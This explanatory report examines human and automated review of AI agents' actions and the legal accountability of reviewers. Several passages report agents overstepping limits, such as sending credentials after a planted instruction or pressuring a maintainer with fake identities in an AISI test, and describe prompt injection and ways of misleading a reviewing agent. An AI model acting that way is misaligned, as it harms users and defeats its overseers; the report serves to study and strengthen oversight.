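*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, a reviewer has to connect the request with the earlier copying and the original instruction.

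They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
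| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

People who caught more unsafe requests also refused more safe ones. If refusing a safe request is as bad as approving an unsafe one, the break-even formula shows that review helps only when more than about 15% of requests are unsafe, and this threshold is almost the same for all four screens. The real share is probably far lower. If it were one in 1,000, a reviewer who performed as these volunteers did with the last screen would refuse nearly 190 safe requests for every unsafe one they stopped. That might be acceptable to prevent a leak of customer data, but not to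 prevent the loss of a scratch file.

The reviewer may also rely on the agent's account of what it is doing. Hossain and colleagues instead took the facts on their screen from a record of the agent's actual operations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a similar precaution with an automated checker for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker doesn't see the agent's messages, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A person who reads those messages could be persuaded by them.

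An accurate record can still be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command rather than its effect on the files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever code the script contains.

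Even experts can take shortcuts when they review an agent's work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. Some found the agent's code so hard to review that they treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

### What the person still has to offer

Users who approve an agent's actions can add their knowledge of what they meant. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Technical skill can't settle which they meant. Anthropic's automated checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that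 Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

Besides providing information, a user can give permission to spend their money or share their data. An agent that correctly predicts which flight someone would choose still needs their consent to charge their card.

People can give permission without understanding what they are permitting. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. The agent sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions, as the instruction appeared to come from the user.

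Sometimes the person has seen something the agent hasn't. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, including in tasks where the fact that made an action harmful was in an email outside the agent's normal path. In one setting, agents opened the email in 0% of runs and took the harmful action in 98.7%. In another, they opened it in 6% and took the harmful action in 92.7%. Agents stopped in eight of the nine runs where they opened the email. A user who had already read it could have prevented nearly all the harm. This advantage may shrink, however, since one DeepSeek model opened the email in 48% of runs when its reasoning mode was on.

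Finally, it helps if a person who isn't trying to finish the task can refuse an action. An agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

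AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The maintainer wasn't supervising the agent and had no stake in its task, which probably made refusing easier. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation, so AISI's staff discovered the activity only after general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. A single refusal can't show how often maintainers catch such changes. AISI also says it can't tell how likely this behaviour is outside its test conditions, or how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

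### How often do users say yes?

Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

Most requests are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Users may also have refused some requests for reasons other than danger. The figure excludes actions that users never had to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval.

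The rejected plans show that users do object to some of what an agent proposes. But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer different choices, so these rejections don't show that they should have refused more commands.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic thinks the experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

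That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruptions are therefore evidence that users were paying some attention, but not that they would notice a harmful action.

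Anthropic also ran a coding study in which it hired 1,053 professional testers and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated checker blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed. Adding their review to the checker would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and no private knowledge of what they wanted. The test measured whether they could spot a dangerous command, which a machine can also do, and left out much of what a real user contributes.

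Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. This comparison is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and a model graded the harm.

### Does approving an agent's actions wear people down?

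Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must do their own work while judging the agent's plans, tool choices and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them, so users approve them quickly. Over time, users also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill they need to notice mistakes.

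Mitchell and colleagues think training could make this worse. If a developer counts approvals as successes, a tired user who accepts a fluent summary teaches the system to produce more fluent summaries. Future agents' actions might then become easier to approve without becoming safer.

They propose six groups of remedies. The examples here apply them to the benefits office.

| Remedy | Example |
| --- | --- |
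| Strategic friction | The caseworker records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and presents all its changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The office plants known errors and checks whether caseworkers catch them |
| Training and exercises | Caseworkers regularly handle some claims without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Caseworkers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks |
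| Role design | The office drops volume targets and chooses reviewers who gain nothing from approving |

Breaks, rotation and planted errors work even when a caseworker's judgement has already started to decline. Having caseworkers judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation has had mixed results in experiments. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse.

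Mitchell and colleagues have stronger evidence for some parts of their argument than for others. The testers' fall from 17% to 5% fits the claim about attention, but it happened within one session, so it may reflect fatigue that a break would cure. For lasting loss of skill, they rely largely on research into other uses of AI and automation and on users' own reports. They describe the training loop as a potential one, and nobody seems to have measured it.

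One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the work proceeds.

### Fewer requests or firmer limits?

If constant requests exhaust people's attention, a developer can have the agent ask for approval less often. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what an agent may do without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, an area with fixed limits on files and network access, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. OpenAI advises Codex users who face too many mundane reviews to adjust the agent's limits first.

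A second AI agent can review the remaining requests, as in an example from Trębacz and colleagues. Of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agents, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but the second agent reviewed them instead and denied seven. The first agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked a person about the other three.

A user can think much more carefully about three questions than about 720. But no person reviewed the 713 approvals as they happened, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewing agent. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the agent isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless.

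A fixed limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention. In the exercise with the stolen credentials, Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defence was to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach or block the outgoing connection. But limits can have gaps. In another case, an outside researcher showed that an agent could leak files through Anthropic's own web service, which the limits had to allow because the product couldn't work without it.

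Leaving users to set the limits may not work well either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another left those decisions to a model. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

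The group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, while people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% and the model blocked 54%. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions case by case. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on users to set firm limits in advance, but it provides little evidence about how well such limits work.

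It also shows that approving each action can catch much more than 13.6% of problems. But Yan's participants saw only 18 requests about everyday matters such as email and purchases, and more than a third of the requests were overreach. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to notice one bad command in a long run of technical ones.

A developer could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, so an agent that stopped only for those would ask for approval about eight times in 1,000 actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners said they care about whether an action can be undone, whether it matches what they wanted, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

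In the benefits office, a fixed rule could stop the agent from ever putting a claimant's address in an email to an employer, but the agent couldn't learn from a general rule that a particular employer is the claimant's former husband. The caseworker might know this, so before the agent contacts anyone, it could show the caseworker the whole message and ask, "Is there any reason this employer shouldn't hear from us?"

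## Who answers for the decision, and should it be the reviewer?

Suppose the caseworker doesn't know that the employer is the claimant's former husband. She approves the agent's email, and he learns the claimant's new address. The log shows the caseworker's name beside the approval, but she didn't write the email, choose the agent or decide that its emails should contain addresses.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliamentary committee. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People also use "accountable" as praise, and in *Two Concepts of Accountability* Bovens distinguishes that virtue from the relationship, which he calls a mechanism. A caseworker who would gladly explain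 every suspension has the virtue, but if nobody has the right to question her, the office lacks the mechanism, even if it prints her name on every letter.

### Judging a case and answering for it

The two jobs need different things, as the benefits office shows.

| | To judge one claim | To answer for how the office decides claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | The payslips, the claimant's account and the payroll rules | How the model dates wages, and how often its flags are wrong |
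| Power | To suspend, keep paying or hold this claim | To change the model, the caseloads or the supplier, or to stop using the model |
| Time | 40 minutes for the file | Enough to study months of decisions |
| Other people | The claimant and employer, who can supply facts | A body that can ask questions and impose consequences |

Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold a reviewer responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar test called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it. Under both tests, a caseworker can be held responsible for not opening a payslip when she had time to, but not for the model routinely dating wages by when the employer paid them.

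Reviewers also can't answer for cases they never see. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives the example of content moderators at social networks. Before a moderator looks at a post, software has already flagged posts that seem suspicious and removed some of them without human review. Clyde wants the executives and engineers who set up this process to answer for it.

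### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to people who protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of Elish's examples is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. As Chiodo and colleagues recount, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly misclassified her, because Uber hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing there. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

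The employee controlled the brake and her own attention, and she had been looking down for about six seconds. Uber controlled the software and the timing of the warning, and it had decided to disable the Volvo's own safety features, which Elish reports would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and prosecutors later charged the employee. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law did not hold the company accountable at all, though Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family.

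Rules can push blame towards the operator before anything goes wrong. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The stall warning misled them by stopping when the plane's angle became extreme and restarting whenever they began to correct it. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this plane. As Elish explains, regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so under that definition a failed handover can only be the pilot's failure.

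The collision of the USS John S. McCain, whose crew lost track of which station was steering, only partly fits the idea. The captain controlled the steering mode and the crew's duties on the bridge, while the Navy controlled the crew's training and had chosen the touchscreen system, which a contractor designed. The captain and a chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, but the Navy also removed the admiral in charge of the fleet, so the blame reached senior command too. In 2019 US accident investigators found that the main cause was the Navy's poor oversight of training and procedures, and that the design of the controls had made mistakes more likely. The design led to changes in equipment but not to criminal charges.

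Blame for the two Boeing 737 Max crashes fell first on the pilots and later on Boeing. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor and left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The pilots could cut power to the motor that MCAS used, but they had to diagnose the problem quickly amid other alarms. After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive said the pilots had not completely followed procedures. Boeing later replaced him, and in 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the regulator. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a technical pilot at Boeing, and a jury acquitted him.

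Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have found the causes. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to its operators that it had delivered nothing. The press learned of this nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. The 737 Max also fits, since the case against Boeing grew as evidence came out. But Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate a concept, so her examples can't show how often operators take blame that belongs to others.

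### Do oversight rules protect the wrong people?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring a reviewer make this problem worse. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. (Crootof and colleagues cite this survey for their figure of more than forty US policies, but most of the documents come from outside the United States.)

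Green argues that most evidence suggests people can't reliably correct algorithms, so rules that assume otherwise make flawed systems look safe. These rules also shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

Green's main example is the Detroit police, who arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. That figure makes both the detective's reliance on a match and the chief's decision to keep the system harder to excuse. Green thinks the chief and the companies bear more of the responsibility, but he doesn't claim that the officers bear none.

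Having a reviewer can also let an agency defend a system in contradictory ways. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the output a "second opinion" for a person to check. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing and upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should ask whether it is good enough to do so.

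Green would make the agency justify the system in writing before using it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned however accurate the system was. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
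| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Under this scheme, a well-tested program could work out which weeks a claimant's wages belong to, but a person would decide whether the claimant meant to cheat. If the agency wanted to combine the program with human judgment, it would have to test that combination in experiments, first with ordinary people and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

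Other researchers draw a less pessimistic conclusion from similar evidence. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the results as mixed and conclude that, to succeed, an overseer must understand the system, be able to intervene, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, and share the aims of the oversight. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to design rules for the person and the machine as one system, as they do for railways and nuclear reactors. Both proposals are compatible with Green's demand for evidence. The main difference is that Green presumes oversight fails until an agency shows otherwise.

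Green also argues that even perfect review would not fix a system whose purpose is unjust, and that it would make the system harder to oppose. This is a good reason to decide whether to use an algorithm before deciding who should check it, but it doesn't bear on whether caseworkers help once an agency has a legitimate reason to use one.

An agency could also use public approval to deflect blame, pointing to the council's vote as it now points to its reviewer, although council members may know less about the system than anyone else involved. They would also vote before some of the faults appeared, and could not foresee, for example, that a payroll company would change its file format two years later. Green asks agencies to keep monitoring how staff use the system, and accepts that involving the public properly is an unsolved problem. But a claimant who has lost this month's payment needs somebody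 who can look at her payslip, however well the agency justified the model.

### How blame changes judgement

Assigning responsibility to a reviewer also affects the reviewer's decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied this using about 131,000 bail cases in Kentucky. Judges made each decision in a few minutes by phone, and a court officer could tell them whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The ratings didn't change, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

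Lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 50% relative to high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing. Part of that rise may have come because the law also required judges to consider the ratings. Albright estimates that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she finds that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

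Albright's explanation is that the recommendation lets a judge share the blame for a bad release with the legislature.

Suppose a judge counts jailing someone as 1 unit of harm and being blamed for a bad release as 5. If half of defendants given money bail can't pay and stay in jail, money bail counts as 0.5 units on average. Release counts as 5 units times the chance of misconduct, so the judge requires money bail when that chance is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%, and the judge no longer requires money bail from defendants whose chance of misconduct is between 10% and 20%.

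The results are strong evidence that recommendations influence judges beyond the information they provide. Protection from blame may explain this, but judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to accept the default than to give a reason for departing from it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough of a reason. Protecting judges from blame isn't necessarily bad. If fear of criticism had been making them too harsh, the protection may have moved their decisions closer to what the law intended.

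The opposite risk is defensive overriding, in which a reviewer rejects good advice to avoid the mistake that would attract blame. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release people. Angelova and colleagues found that some judges became harsher after someone else on pretrial release was arrested for a violent crime, and Albright suggests that blame may explain this. Those judges may have been reacting to public scrutiny rather than misjudging the risk.

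A newspaper story about a family whose payments were wrongly suspended could have this effect in the benefits office. By the office's own standards, a caseworker should suspend payments when the claimant is more than two-thirds likely to be ineligible. If the caseworker fears blame for a wrongful suspension as much as a further $600 loss, the threshold rises to 1,200/1,500, or 80%. The caseworker would then keep paying a claimant who is 75% likely to be ineligible, although the model was right to flag the claim and the office would want the payments stopped.

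### Is it harder to blame someone when you can explain more?

The classification that Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner comes from computability theory. They treat the reviewer as an oracle, an outside source that a program pauses to question before continuing with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and the option to stop the whole process doesn't count.

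| Set-up | Real questions | In the benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the process | A caseworker can halt a suspension but change nothing else |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the output | A caseworker sees the model's score and chooses what to do |
| Involved interaction | Several, with computing in between | A caseworker corrects a wage date, the model scores the claim again, and the caseworker responds to the new score |

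A person whose effect on the computation is "trivial" can still have a large effect on somebody's life. A caseworker who can halt a suspension, for example, has power over the outcome that matters most to the claimant.

They argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it. When a person answers several questions, each question reveals something about what the program is doing, so one large black box becomes several small ones. But the answers affect later steps, so it becomes hard to tell which answer caused a bad result. With a single approval at the end, everyone can see who approved, but there may be nobody who can explain the program's recommendation.

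The mathematics defines the set-ups but doesn't prove the trade-off, which rests on an informal argument about how people and programs become entangled. Good records could weaken the trade-off, because if the office logs every answer, an investigator can change one and run the program again. Suppose a caseworker entered the wrong month for a wage and the program then confirmed its flag. Running it again with the right month would show whether the error mattered. This is harder after a long exchange, because a different answer might have led the program to ask a question that nobody answered.

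A single approval can also make it easy to blame the wrong person, because it draws attention to whoever clicked. Chiodo and colleagues want courts to be cautious about blaming the reviewer in any of these set-ups. For entangled cases, they look to British claims by workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show whose asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay according to its share of the exposure. Within months, Parliament changed that rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one responsible employer. A similar rule would suit a benefits claimant better, since she could recover her money without working out whether the caseworker, the agency or the supplier had contributed most.

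### Can a person oversee their own work?

Baum and Laux discuss a related problem, which arises when an agency relies on a caseworker both to approve decisions and to notice when the decision process is failing. She then has to oversee something she helps to run. This can create a conflict of interest, and long involvement with the system's output may make her less likely to question it. In the heart-sound trial, few participants mentioned unprompted that the AI was failing, even though they rejected many of its answers.

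Sometimes nobody else can do both jobs, and taking part in the process does make a person familiar with it. Baum and Laux suggest two ways to reduce the problem. The agency can split oversight by level, so that the caseworker watches individual decisions, a second person looks for patterns across them, and a third checks that the agency is following the law. It can also compare the caseworker's decisions with an independent benchmark, such as a blind second review, and show her where they differ. Baum and Laux accept that neither remedy removes the tension.

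### An allocation for the benefits office

Before the system starts, the agency can decide who answers for what. In the table, the system owner is the senior official who chose to use the model.

| Who | Controls | Answers for | Answers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworker | The decision on each claim they review | Checking the evidence and recording honest reasons | The manager |
| Manager | Caseloads, training and targets | Giving caseworkers enough time and the freedom to disagree | The system owner |
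| System owner | Whether and how the agency uses the model | The overall pattern of mistakes, and any known fault the agency tolerates | Auditors, the legislature and the courts |
| Supplier | The model's design, testing and updates | Faults it should have found, and honest figures on errors | The system owner, under the contract, and the courts |
| Appeal body | The result of each disputed claim | Deciding independently and reporting repeated faults | A higher court |

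Suppose an audit finds the following causes for the 120 wrong decisions that the office still makes each month on flagged claims.

| Cause | Wrong decisions | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The payslip wasn't in the file, and caseworkers had too many cases to phone anyone | 50 | The manager |
| A caseworker overlooked clear evidence in the file | 35 | The caseworker |
| An office rule required the wrong result | 10 | The system owner |
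| The caseworker made a reasonable decision on misleading evidence | 25 | Nobody is at fault |

If the agency looked only at the signatures, it would blame caseworkers for all 120. Blaming them may be unfair even for the 35. If most caseworkers also miss the same kind of mistake in seeded cases, the problem probably lies with the training or the screen rather than with the caseworker who happened to get the real case.

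The first row could also change. If the supplier had known that the model misdated wages and hadn't told the agency, the supplier should answer for much of it. If the system owner had known and refused to pay for more staff, responsibility would move from the manager to the owner. A written allocation of responsibility wouldn't stop a supplier from arguing that human examiners had made the decisions, as two companies did in the Michigan lawsuit, but a court could compare that argument with the allocation.

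Working out who was at fault should not delay the claimant's money, because the agency can correct the payment as soon as it finds the mistake.

### Should the caseworker do both jobs?

There are good reasons for the person who judges a claim to also explain the decision. The caseworker who phoned the claimant knows why she believed or doubted the story, while another official could only repeat her notes. A caseworker who expects questions also has a reason to open the payslip. If the agency separates the two jobs completely, a claimant may end up speaking to someone who can't change the decision.

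The main danger is that the agency will judge caseworkers by how their decisions turn out. Suppose a caseworker keeps paying ten claimants who each have a 60% chance of being ineligible. This is what the office wants, because 60% is below its two-thirds threshold, but about six of the ten payments will be mistakes. A manager who punishes her for those six will teach her to suspend all ten. The manager should instead ask whether she checked the evidence that was available and gave her real reasons.

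A caseworker with 40 minutes, a telephone and the authority to disagree with the model can reasonably both judge a claim and answer for her judgment. The system owner should still answer for the model, and the appeal body should be independent of both. If the office cuts her time to five minutes a file, the suspension letter should carry the owner's name instead of hers.

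## When does the law count a person's involvement as real?

If the benefits office cuts a caseworker's time from 40 minutes to five, it may also change which laws apply to the suspension. Data protection law in the European Union, the UK and California gives people extra rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. An organisation can avoid those rules by having a person make the decision, so courts and regulators need to tell whether the person really made it. Their standard is usually called meaningful human involvement.

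### When a score is already a decision

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's benefits clearly qualifies. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

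Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Europe's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines in 2018 that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If "solely" were read literally, a single click by a caseworker would be enough to avoid the article. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies a computer's output without influencing the result. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

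In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the article, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit rating agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at her score, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

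On that view, the woman would have had nobody to turn to, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, hadn't made a decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan.

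After this ruling, a bank can't keep a credit score outside Article 22 just by having a clerk make the final decision, if the clerk follows the score nearly every time. But the court didn't say how closely the clerk has to follow the score for Article 22 to apply. In the original benefits example, caseworkers confirmed 84% of the flags after reading the files and phoning claimants, so both the flags and the calls clearly influenced them. The SCHUFA case also involved two separate organisations, so it is uncertain how a court would treat an agency that acts on its own scores.

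### Uber, with and without reviewers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, summarised the decision in October in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to the summary, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the low ratings persisted. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were off. The case covers events between 2018 and 2022.

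The AP found that nobody had reviewed these Uber deactivations, so the quality of review was not at issue. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations.

Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also denied ever automating a permanent deactivation and said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, so the fine could still be reduced or annulled. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*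 (2026) cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

If the AP's view is upheld on appeal, reviewing an automatic suspension afterward won't make it lawful. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. The benefits office would have the same problem if it stopped payments automatically and sent the file to a caseworker a week later, because the claimant could miss the rent in the meantime.

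In an earlier Dutch case, drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts for alleged fraud, and Uber replied that members of its risk team had examined their cases. A district court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because Uber hadn't shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't established what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person.

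That judgment put the burden of proof on Uber. Its staff may have studied the files carefully, but without evidence of what they knew and did, the court had no reason to assume that they had.

### The UK's new rules

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the regulator describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. A British organisation can now automate important decisions in most cases if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for health data and other especially sensitive information.

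Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO published its draft interpretation of that phrase on 31 March. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
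- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, before the organisation applies it, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because the designer isn't considering any particular person, and neither does entering data for it to process. Under this draft, the fraud finding would not have counted as a human decision just because the Michigan employee typed Hyon Pak's handwritten answers into MiDAS.

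The ICO also distinguishes human involvement in a decision from human intervention afterwards. In one of its examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains. That review may be a good safeguard, but the original decision is still solely automated.

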